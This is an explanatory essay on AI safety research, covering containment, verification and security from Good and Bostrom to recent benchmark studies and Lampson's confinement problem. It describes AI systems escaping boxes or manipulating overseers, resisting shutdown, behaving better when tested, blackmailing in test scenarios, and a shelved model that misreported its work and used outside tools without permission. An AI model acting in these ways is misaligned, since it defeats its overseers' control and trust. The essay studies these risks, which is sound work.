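# AI Safety as a Research Discipline: Containment, Verification and Security

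## What the field studies and how it formed

AI safety is the field of research that works to prevent artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing harm. These harms range from a self-driving car misreading a junction to the possibility that people lose control of systems far more capable than themselves. Most AI researchers work instead on making systems more capable. The same companies often do both kinds of work, and researchers disagree about where the line between them runs. Within AI safety, three technical programmes aim to keep advanced systems under human control: containment, verification and security engineering. Each grew out of an older branch of computer science. Programmers were isolating untrusted software, proving programs correct and keeping out intruders decades before capable AI systems existed.

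### The basic terms

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to run its servers. An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps with tools such as code execution or web access. This one installs updates, restarts crashed programs, moves data between machines and deletes unneeded files.

*Capabilities research* is work meant to enable AI systems to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. For example, it might let this agent look after ten thousand machines instead of a hundred. *AI safety research* is work meant to prevent AI systems from causing harm, for instance by making sure the agent does not wipe the customer database while freeing up disk space.

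*Alignment* means making a system's own aims and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Suppose the company scores the agent by how few alarms the servers raise. An aligned agent repairs the faults, but a misaligned one may earn the same score by switching off the alarms. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) uses a wider definition, in which an aligned system behaves according to the values of a particular entity, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The choice of entity matters a good deal, because an agent could be perfectly aligned with an employer who uses it to rob other people.

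*Containment*, called "confinement" or "boxing" in older texts, restricts what a system can reach or affect, whatever its aims. The company might run its agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet connection and no password to the backups. This limits the damage the agent can do but doesn't improve its aims.

*Verification* here means formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system, or a model of it, meets a specification. A specification states exactly what the system must or must not do. For example, engineers could try to prove that the program carrying out the agent's commands will never erase the last copy of a file. Such a proof would cover every command the agent could issue, including those no tester thought of, but it would not protect against anything the specification leaves out, such as a command that sends the file to a stranger.

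*Security* means defending the system and its surroundings against attackers. An outsider might plant instructions in an error log, hoping the agent will read and obey them. A thief might steal the model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The agent itself is also a possible attacker, so security partly overlaps with containment.

### From Good's condition to a named field

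The concern that machines could escape human control is about as old as the computer. Alan Turing remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage; Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage among other early warnings. Later researchers kept returning to an argument by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design one better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell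 us how to keep it under control".

People who quote this passage often drop the condition, as Gizmodo noted in an article on Good. They also tend to drop the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Under Good's condition, the machine that needs controlling would supply the advice on how to control it, but nobody could safely rely on that advice unless the machine were already docile. At least some of the work on control therefore has to be done before the machine is built.

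In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and thought that Good had not followed the idea through to its most disturbing consequences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining such machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He compared the machine to a person locked in a house, with limited communication to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that one hour for them is more than a century for the prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. The argument depends on the masters acting on what they hear. Ignoring the machine completely would be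 safer, but would leave little reason to keep it.

Vinge objected to built-in rules on economic grounds. He argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it less able than machines without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous models. The argument does not depend on a millionfold speed-up, because it applies to any safety measure that reduces performance.

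Institutions began to take up these speculations in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Burden and colleagues, its original mission was to build safe advanced AI itself. It later gave that up, turned to the dangers of AI, and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues stated the aim in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* as lowering the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. In 2005 the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford.

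Thinkers of this period recast the old fear in the language of decision theory. They treated an AI system as an agent that picks whichever action best achieves its goal. Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal gives such an agent reason to preserve itself, gather resources and resist changes to the goal, since it will achieve less if someone switches it off or rewrites its goal. Bostrom argued that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a more intelligent system would not necessarily be kinder. Much of this reasoning depends on the assumption that an AI system maximises something, but Burden and colleagues point out that human beings do not obviously maximise anything, and that nobody knows whether a generally intelligent machine would have to.

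The field's label dates from 2011, when the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called for "AI safety engineering" at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Yampolskiy listed failures that AI systems had already produced and argued that such failures would become more frequent and more serious as the systems became more capable. This gave engineers a familiar way to approach the subject, by learning from a record of accidents.

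### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it aims at

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a large audience and gave the field a distinction it still uses. The book describes a "control problem", which John Danaher, who summarised the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, explains with the example of a house purchase. A buyer too busy to view houses hires an agent to do it. The agent wants the fee, will never have to live in the house, and knows far better than the buyer how many houses he viewed. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Bostrom distinguishes two versions of it in AI development. The familiar one is between a backer and the engineers paid to build an advanced AI. The stranger one is between the engineers and the AI, which is their agent and may become more intelligent than they are.

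Bostrom divides the remedies into *capability control*, which limits what the system can do, and *motivation selection*, which shapes what it aims at. In the server example, withholding the backup password is capability control, and training the agent to care about keeping the backups intact is motivation selection. Containment is a form of capability control, and alignment is a form of motivation selection.

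There are four capability control methods in Danaher's account:

- **Boxing** narrows the channels between the system and the world, physically or by restricting the flow of information. A system that nobody interacts with is useless, however, and a clever one may manipulate the people it does interact with.
- **Incentive methods** arrange the surroundings so that cooperating pays.
- **Stunting** handicaps the system with slow hardware, little memory or restricted data. Too much of it leaves an ordinary, dull program, and too little leaves a system able to overcome the handicap. Even a data set confined to the chemistry of peptides might allow a very intelligent system to infer a lot about other things.
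- **Tripwires** are tests and detectors that trigger a shutdown, for example when the system tries to communicate outside its box, when its abilities jump, or when its internal representation of its goals changes. Developers may grow impatient with tripwires that keep interrupting their progress.

Bostrom illustrates the incentive method with an imagined AI whose only ultimate aim is to receive reward tokens, which are secret strings of numbers that its makers prepare in advance and can destroy. The first token yields 99% of all the utility the AI could ever have, the next yields 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, that cooperating brings the risk below 1%, and that losing a token ends the supply. If the remaining utility is 1, cooperation is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, even if no tokens arrive after the next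 one. Misbehaviour is worth at most 0.98, even if every later token arrives too. The difference is small, but an AI that maximises expected utility will cooperate.

Bostrom nevertheless doubts that the scheme would work. The AI might take its own precautions against incompetence in the people who administer the tokens, or against whoever replaces them, and those precautions could endanger everyone else. People also might not be able to tell whether the AI's work was benefiting them.

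*Motivation selection method*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists four approaches from Bostrom's book to shaping an AI system's motives. Direct specification writes out the system's goals or rules. Domesticity gives the system modest goals that keep its activities small. Indirect normativity specifies a procedure for the system to work out the right values. Augmentation starts from a mind whose motives are already acceptable, such as a human one, and makes it more intelligent.

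Bostrom treats capability control as a supplement to all this. *Superintelligence 20*, an instalment of an online reading guide, summarises his position as being that capability control is a short-term measure and that people will at some point want to select the motives of their AIs. This is because limits work against the system's abilities, so they weaken as those abilities grow. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) argued that human hackers find bugs in secure software all the time and get into disconnected networks by deceiving employees, so nobody should feel confident of holding a superintelligence forever. Shared values do not weaken in the same way. Bostrom hopes that greater intelligence would even help, since a suitably built system could use it to learn what people value, and would then be safe even if it escaped.

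*Superintelligence 13*, an earlier part of the same guide, compares capability control to slowing down AI research. Capability control gains time, but a less careful developer may meanwhile build an unrestrained system that overtakes the restrained one. The guide adds that this view may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI could still do useful work and might help bring about a more stable situation.

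Other objections in the guide go deeper. The science writer Brian Clegg thought Bostrom had given too little attention to simply cutting off an AI's power, if necessary at the power station. The technology writer Kevin Kelly held that engineers would reprogram any AI whose decisions they disliked, and that so far as he knew no AI had yet made a decision its creators regretted. That last point looks weaker since 2026, when OpenAI agents left their sandbox and broke into the servers of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The economist Robin Hanson doubted that values matter so much. He argued that people trust their neighbours because the same institutions keep the peace among all of them, and that AIs could live under such institutions too.

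Capability control has a larger role than the word "supplement" suggests, because Bostrom's own approach faces a difficulty. He does not think good behavior is enough to establish a system's aims, since a system with bad aims could behave well for as long as that served them. Until researchers have a better way to check, they will be running systems whose aims they do not know and will have to rely on limiting what those systems can do. Bostrom's argument against boxes concerns superintelligence and does not rule out a box that holds a weaker system.

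### The four questions of 2015

Until 2015, the discussion was largely confined to philosophers and a few small institutes. That year, mainstream AI researchers joined in, at least on paper, by signing the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories stated that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are neutral as to purpose, and recommended more work on making systems robust and beneficial. More than 11,000 people have signed, including the founders of the AI company DeepMind, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Signing committed them to little, since the letter takes no position on how large the dangers are and does not call for a slowdown.

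The substance was in the accompanying agenda. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, covered economics and law as well, but their lasting contribution was to sort the computer science by the ways in which a system can fail. They asked four questions:

- **Verification:** how can one prove that a system has the formal properties one wanted? ("Did I build the system right?")
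- **Validity:** how can one ensure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted behaviour or consequences? ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security:** how can one stop unauthorised people from deliberately manipulating the system?
- **Control:** how can people keep meaningful control once the system is running? ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

Verification research could build on seL4, a complete operating-system kernel that researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification, which gave a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. AI systems are harder to verify because their designers only partly know the environment the system will act in, whereas a kernel's designers know how the underlying machine works. Systems that learn are harder still, because the available statistical guarantees mostly assumed unrealistically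 simple settings and even there required enormous amounts of data to be meaningful. Russell and colleagues add a long-term problem with systems that rewrite themselves. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a powerful formal system cannot, in the obvious way, establish that another system like it is reliable, so a program cannot straightforwardly prove that its own successor is trustworthy.

Validity concerns the failures that a verification proof does not rule out. A verification theorem for an agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a theorem can be true and still not help, either because φ is false or because ψ is not what anybody wanted. For example, engineers might prove that the server agent backs up every machine on the company's list, but a machine missing from the list will still lose its data. As an example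 of a wrong ψ, Russell and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt repeatedly. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can catch this kind of mistake directly, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the specification against.

The difficulty grows for very capable systems because nobody can write down human preferences across every domain of life. Russell and colleagues therefore place research on learning values under validity. This research includes inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's preferences from their behavior. Most of what researchers now call alignment falls under validity.

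Near-term security meant familiar work such as removing exploitable bugs and detecting intrusions. The new ideas were in the long-term part, where Russell and colleagues write that if researchers have not solved validity and control, it may be useful to build "containers" for AI systems that might behave badly in a less controlled environment. If containing AI systems in general proves too hard, they suggest designing the system and its container together. They also expect computer security to benefit from having to defend against attacks from "within" a system. Containment thus entered the agenda as a fallback, which is roughly the role Bostrom had given it.

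Control covers handovers between machine and human, as when an automated car returns the wheel to its driver. It also covers the harder problem of systems that resist their operators. A system that selects the best actions for completing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including its operators. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it does not resist when people correct it or shut it down. Giving it a shutdown button is not enough, according to work by Nate Soares and others that Burden and colleagues describe. The system will resist if it assigns too little value to a press of the button, and it has an incentive to make its operators press it if it assigns too much. Setting the value so that the system is indifferent does not solve the problem, because it may then take large risks and force a shutdown whenever the outcome is less than excellent.

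### Where the four questions went

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine-learning researchers a more practical list in 2016. Two of its six authors, Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter as graduate students. The paper's five problems are harmful side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their own reward signal, supervision of work too extensive for people to check, safe exploration, and inputs that differ from those in training. Most of these are questions of validity under new names. Side effects and exploited rewards come from a faulty ψ, and problems with unfamiliar inputs come from a false φ. Researchers could now study all five by experiment, on systems they already had. Governments followed in 2023, when Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute around the time of the AI safety summit that Britain hosted in November.

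The later programmes divide the questions unevenly. Formal verification kept the verification question, and its researchers now prove properties of neural networks as well as of ordinary software. Guaranteed safe AI, a more ambitious line of work, seeks proofs about what a system does to the world. This requires writing down a model of that world, φ, which takes on half of the validity question. Security engineering covers the threat from unauthorised people and has added the theft of model weights, which the 2015 agenda did not single out. Alignment research covers most of the validity question, as well as corrigible systems, which accept correction.

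Containment is not one of the four questions. It grew out of a few sentences about containers in the discussion of security. It also helps with control, because operators can stop a system more easily if it has not copied itself elsewhere or locked them out. The systems that might need containment were largely hypothetical in 2015, but the need is more pressing for an agent that has a company's passwords and an internet connection.

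## How the aims of safety research differ from those of capabilities research

Capabilities researchers succeed when they show that a system can do something, while safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something dangerous, even in unusual conditions or when somebody is trying to make it happen. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) separates this difference from a second, which is that capabilities researchers usually measure average performance while safety researchers have to consider the worst outcome. A study can get one of these right and the other wrong. For example, a team might attack its own system in a hundred ways, looking for dangerous behaviour, but report only the average result, which would hide a single disastrous attack.

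### What a score of 99.9% leaves out

Suppose the agent that runs a company's servers acts correctly in 99.9% of its actions. On most benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule), that would be an excellent result. But an agent managing thousands of machines might take a million actions in a few months, about 1,000 of them wrong. If a job needs 1,000 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of finishing it without an error is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

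The average also doesn't show what kinds of errors the agent makes. Suppose in 999 of the 1,000 errors the agent restarts the wrong program, and in the other it deletes the only copy of the customer database. A rival agent is right only 99.8% of the time, but all of its 2,000 errors are harmless restarts. A benchmark would rank the first agent higher, but the company would be better off with the second. Navaie therefore argues that the 0.1% of cases that failed are more informative than the score, because those are the cases a safety claim has to rule out.

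Engineers often measure reliability in "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 99.9% is three nines, and each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. For most products, the remaining risk eventually becomes low enough to accept. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that this never happens with the risk of a catastrophe humanity could not recover from, because such a catastrophe must not happen even once. The paper concludes that adding nines remains valuable no matter how many a system already has.

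All these figures are for ordinary conditions. If an attacker finds that a certain line in an error log makes the agent hand over a password, they can use that line every time. The agent's failure rate is then close to 100% for that attacker, but still 0.1% for everyone else.

### Why testing is not enough, and what a safety case adds

A single test can prove that a failure is possible, but passing many tests can only limit how high the failure rate is likely to be, not prove that it is zero. If an agent passes n tests without a failure, and the tests are a fair sample of its future work, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A thousand clean tests therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a million actions. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a million would take about three million clean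 tests.

Regulators of commercial aviation set a target of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Test flights alone could not show that an aircraft meets this target, because that would take three billion hours without an accident, or more than 300,000 years of flying. Engineers instead rely on knowing how each part fails and on showing that no likely combination of failures would bring the aircraft down. Navaie thinks AI researchers cannot simply adopt the same target, because they have no accident statistics and no settled list of the ways a system can fail, and because the behaviour of AI systems keeps changing.

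The assumption that the tests are a fair sample is also doubtful for AI systems. The possible inputs to a general-purpose system are practically unlimited, so testers cannot try them all, and hostile users look for the ones testers missed. A capable system may also detect that it is being tested and behave better during the test. If it does, a clean result is weak evidence of safety and might even be a sign of this behaviour.

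Researchers who accept this look for a different kind of evidence, which Navaie describes as "a safety case rather than a performance plot". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the server agent, the main claim might be that it will not destroy customer data while maintaining this company's machines. That claim would rest on narrower ones, each needing its own evidence: the agent has no password to the backups, a separate program blocks deletion commands, and staff can restore any machine within an hour. Test results would be part of the case, but a reviewer could also question the logic, for instance by asking whether the agent could get the backup password from another machine.

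A safety case moves the burden of proof from the critic to the developer. A company ships ordinary software unless somebody finds a serious fault. With a safety case, the developer has to persuade a reviewer who starts by assuming the claim is false, and finding no fault is not enough. Navaie adds that the worse and harder to reverse the possible harm is, the stricter the evidence should be. Even a good case doesn't provide certainty. Navaie compares it to a clinical trial, which cannot cover every patient but makes a claim about a drug much easier to check and dispute.

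Safety researchers do not yet work to this standard. In a pilot study, Navaie read ten published alignment papers and found that nine seriously discussed their limitations. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers read by one person are a small sample, but if independent checking were common, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

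### Judging research by its effect on both

One research project can serve both aims, so the aims alone don't separate safety projects from capabilities projects. For example, a better understanding of the world makes the server agent more useful and less likely to delete something important by mistake. To judge such cases, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that a safety project should improve safety *relative to* general capabilities, such as accuracy on typical tasks and the ability to reason and plan.

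Hendrycks and Mazeika compare two ways of improving a model, A. One team produces model B, which scores higher on a safety measure but is otherwise no more capable. Another team produces model C, which makes the same gain on that measure because it is more capable all round. A more capable model has fewer accidents, but it is also more dangerous in the hands of a criminal or outside its operators' control, so it is unclear whether C lowers the total risk. They call C's unintended gain in capability a *capabilities externality* and say that researchers should improve the "safety-capabilities ratio".

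Hendrycks and Mazeika use the ratio of safety to capabilities as a figure of speech and give no formula for calculating it. They advise researchers to test a new method on both its safety goal and standard measures of capability, and to publish both results. They try this on anomaly detection, in which a system identifies inputs unlike those it was trained on. Image classifiers become better at this as they become more accurate, so a more accurate classifier would look like progress in safety. However, some methods improve detection by much more than the gain in accuracy would predict, and Hendrycks and Mazeika would credit these as safety research.

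### The "Safetywashing" study

Two years later, a team that included both of them applied the idea to the field's own benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked how many safety benchmarks a developer could improve on just by building a more capable model. If there were many, companies could present ordinary progress as progress in safety, the practice the title refers to.

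To measure capability with a single number, the researchers collected the scores of 27 base models (trained only to predict text) and 26 chat models (trained further to follow instructions) on 12 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns that differs most between models. Each model's weighted sum is its capabilities score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation among chat models and 78% among base models. Among base models, it also correlated almost perfectly (0.965) with the amount of computation used in training.

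Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates this strongly with capabilities is hard to distinguish from another test of capability. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. The table shows some of their results for chat models, with all scores arranged so that higher means safer.

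| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising stronger systems) | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
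| Resisting "jailbreak" prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Not echoing the answer a user seems to want | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks closely followed capability. Most of the others had little relation to it, and a few got worse as models became more capable. Ren and colleagues argued that nobody could have reliably predicted this from the benchmarks' names or the arguments for them.

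Calibration is a good example. A model is well calibrated if, for instance, it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20. If a model states confidence c and is right a fraction a of the time at that confidence, its Brier score is the average of (a − c)², which measures calibration, plus the average of a(1 − a), which does not. Two perfectly calibrated models both have zero for the first term, but if one is right half the time and the other 95% of the time, their Brier scores are 0.25 and about 0.05, where lower is better. A developer could therefore use the Brier score to report a large improvement in calibration when only accuracy had improved.

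The team concluded that if a safety property improves whenever models become more capable, capabilities researchers will deliver it anyway, so safety researchers should spend their time on problems that remain or get worse. This is a sensible rule for dividing up work but a weaker guide to what safety is, because a model that knows nothing about moral norms would be hazardous even if a better model would fix the problem. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, an online summary of the study, the team also conceded that a high correlation may only mean that the benchmark fails to measure the danger it is named after, and that correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA scores had correlated less strongly with capability among weaker models, and the team expected sycophancy to follow the same pattern.

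### What later measurements found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, but more recent work has partly replicated its results. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They again found that several kinds of safety benchmark, including those on ethics and bias, correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. For two of these kinds, privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation was strongly negative, meaning that more capable models tended to do worse.

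One of their examples shows how a test of reasoning can be labeled a safety test. In one item from the bias benchmark BBQ, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A model might answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Companies often publish accuracy on BBQ as their only measure of bias when they release a new model.

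Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked models quite differently, a problem the 2024 study had not looked for. How a benchmark collects and scores answers, for example by multiple choice or by having another model grade free text, predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the concept did. Low agreement with capability is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark measures safety, because it may measure something else or very little.

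Studies that observe what agents do, rather than ask them questions, have mostly found a weak link between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's position in a public popularity ranking and its tendency to avoid dangerous actions. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) examines why capability and safety can look related. An agent that operates a phone badly may avoid doing harm only because it never reaches the dangerous step. Across eight phone-operating agents, general performance correlated at 0.906 with taking any relevant action at the critical moment, but at only 0.239 with choosing the safe one. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary phone tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but when they acted at a dangerous moment, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%.

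Newer models can be more capable without being much better at avoiding harm. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which scores both, Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.71 points more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly worse at avoiding harm. Newer Gemini models gained about 0.6 points in capability and at most 0.1 in avoiding harm.

Some claims that more capable models are less safe need careful interpretation. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) warns that the most capable models often had lower safety scores. Half of that score rewards poor performance on tests of hazardous biological knowledge, so a model that knows more biology loses points by definition. The same is true of the −0.88 in the table above. These figures show that capable models know more dangerous things, which matters, but not that they behave worse.

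Small samples are another reason for caution. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks for agents. With seven models, two of the safety scores seemed to trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. More knowledgeable models did better at retail service tasks (0.60) but were more likely to blackmail or leak secrets in invented scenarios (−0.44). When newer models were added, that last correlation shrank to −0.16, too uncertain to establish any trend. The 2024 study had 26 chat models, so its largest correlations are probably sound, but its smaller ones could easily change.

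Wang and colleagues also show that a safety score can reward a model that makes no judgement. In the benchmark R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" identifies all of them and is right 52.7% of the time. This gives it an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models.

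In most of these results, scores largely correlate with capability on benchmarks that test what a model knows or which answer people prefer, but mostly do not on benchmarks that record what an agent does when it has a chance to cause harm.

### Three hard cases

*Training from human feedback* is the best-known method that serves both aims. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more of the kind that people prefer. People prefer answers that politely decline to help with a crime and code that works, so this training made models both safer and more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika did not count most of it as safety research because "users prefer smarter models", and the high figure for MT-Bench supports their view. Others reply that feedback training improves how readily people can direct an AI, which is different from what the AI can do.

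Each is right about part of the method. Teaching a model to decline dangerous requests passes Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, and teaching it to write better summaries does not. But Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Further training can also damage other safety properties. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models.

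*Interpretability* research studies the numbers inside a model to work out how it reaches its answers. If engineers could see that the server agent had recognised a test, they would know not to trust its good behaviour. The same tools might show them why it is slow to diagnose a broken disk and help them fix that. The proposed test for safety research is of little use here, at least for now, because it requires a measure of the safety gain. Ren and colleagues left transparency out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. Whether an interpretability project counts as safety work therefore depends on what people expect to do with it, and Ren and colleagues wanted to replace that sort of argument with measurement.

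*Robustness* means continuing to work properly when inputs are strange or hostile. Self-driving cars need it before anyone can sell them, which makes it look like a capability, but only one of the two kinds measured rises with ordinary accuracy. Image models' performance on natural photographs chosen because classifiers find them difficult had a correlation of 0.979 with ordinary accuracy. The correlation was −0.418 when an attacker computed tiny changes to each image to fool the model being tested. Language models showed a similar division between difficult questions and jailbreaks. Developers trying to raise average performance will apparently get robustness to difficult inputs as they go, but they can't expect to get robustness to attacks that way. The server agent needs robustness to attacks when somebody has planted instructions in its error log.

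### Can the two be separated at all?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to distinguish safety research from capabilities research. One argument is that safety includes competence. An agent with the goal of protecting a database can still destroy it by misreading a command. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) accordingly counts an action as safe only if it accomplishes the task, the agent stays within the authority it was given, and the agent rejects control by an attacker.

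This is a fair point about finished systems, but it doesn't show that research on the three conditions is all one activity. The two phone agents were equally competent but differed greatly in safety, so something other than competence must explain the gap. Wang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. After they adjusted for capability, the company that built a model still accounted for about a third of the variation in one safety measure and more than half in another. These figures are rough because there were only a few models per company, and we can't tell from them which of a company's choices mattered. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability much more than would be expected from general improvement.

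A more practical argument is that safety researchers have to help build the most capable models because some dangers appear only in those. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that plenty of important problems can be studied without them, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on competition to build human-level AI, adds that racing developers spend less time at each level of capability. Safety researchers then have less time to study each generation of models before the next one arrives, which makes access to better models less valuable.

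The economic argument is harder to answer. Vinge warned that competition favours machines without restrictive rules. Researchers now use the term *safety tax* for the lost performance and extra work involved in making a model safe, and *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) observes that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. A method that also makes the model more capable has a negative tax, and companies will adopt it soonest, but Hendrycks and Mazeika mark down this kind of method. Their test is good at identifying work that would not happen without safety researchers, but a method can do well on it and never be used.

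Both concerns imply that researchers should measure both effects. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study of AI systems doing alignment research, did so for ten kinds of failure, checking that the fixes had not damaged the models' mathematics, college-level knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It acknowledges that the fixes may have harmed abilities it did not check. Nobody can measure every capability, so any claim that a method leaves capabilities unchanged is provisional.

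### When a safety criterion stopped a release

In September 2026 the two aims came into conflict at OpenAI. The company had planned to add a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to ChatGPT and Codex in October. The model was a success by the usual standards of capabilities research. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in the Wall Street Journal that it was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks from start to finish without help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (quoted in Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

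Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. A measure that records only whether the agent finished the task would miss both faults, and might reward the second, because an agent that stops to ask permission finishes fewer tasks unaided.

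Zeff called OpenAI's decision to give up releasing GPT-6.1 Astra a rare case of a major developer doing so over safety. It shows that a company can put a safety criterion ahead of a gain in capability. However, OpenAI chose the criterion and judged the result itself, and its tests found a fault, which is easier than showing that a model is safe. If the model had passed, that would have been much weaker evidence of safety than the failure was of a fault.

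## Containment: running a system whose aims are unknown

Developers have to run a system at least to test it, even when they cannot tell what its aims are, and containment makes this less dangerous. Computer scientists first studied containment so that people could use a stranger's program without giving the stranger their data.

### Lampson's confinement problem

In the early 1970s, many people shared each large computer and could run one another's programs. Suppose a customer runs a stranger's program to calculate his income tax. The computer can stop the program from opening his other files, but it has to let the program read his income. Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) pointed out that such a program can still harm the customer by getting the tax wrong or by passing his income on to its owner. The customer can use a wrong result as evidence to demand compensation,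 but a leak usually leaves no trace.

Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the *confinement problem*. A solution must prevent leaks from any program, including one written to leak, even if some harmless programs stop working as a result.

Information can leave by three kinds of channel. A *storage channel* is any place where the confined program can write something and an unconfined program can read it, at once or later. A *legitimate channel* is an output that the program's owner is entitled to see, such as the bill. A *covert channel* is a route that nobody designed to carry information at all, for instance a side effect of the program's running that somebody outside can observe. (Security engineers now usually count misused storage as a covert channel too.)

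The simplest way to close all these channels is to let the program keep no memory between uses and never call another program. Lampson called this rule "total isolation" and thought it impractical, because a program needs the operating system even to read its input. He therefore relaxed it to let a confined program call any program that is also confined or that the customer trusts. The operating system must be trusted, because it does the confining. It deserves that trust only if its designers find and block every channel. Lampson, whose own list contained only the kinds of channel he had been able to think of, doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

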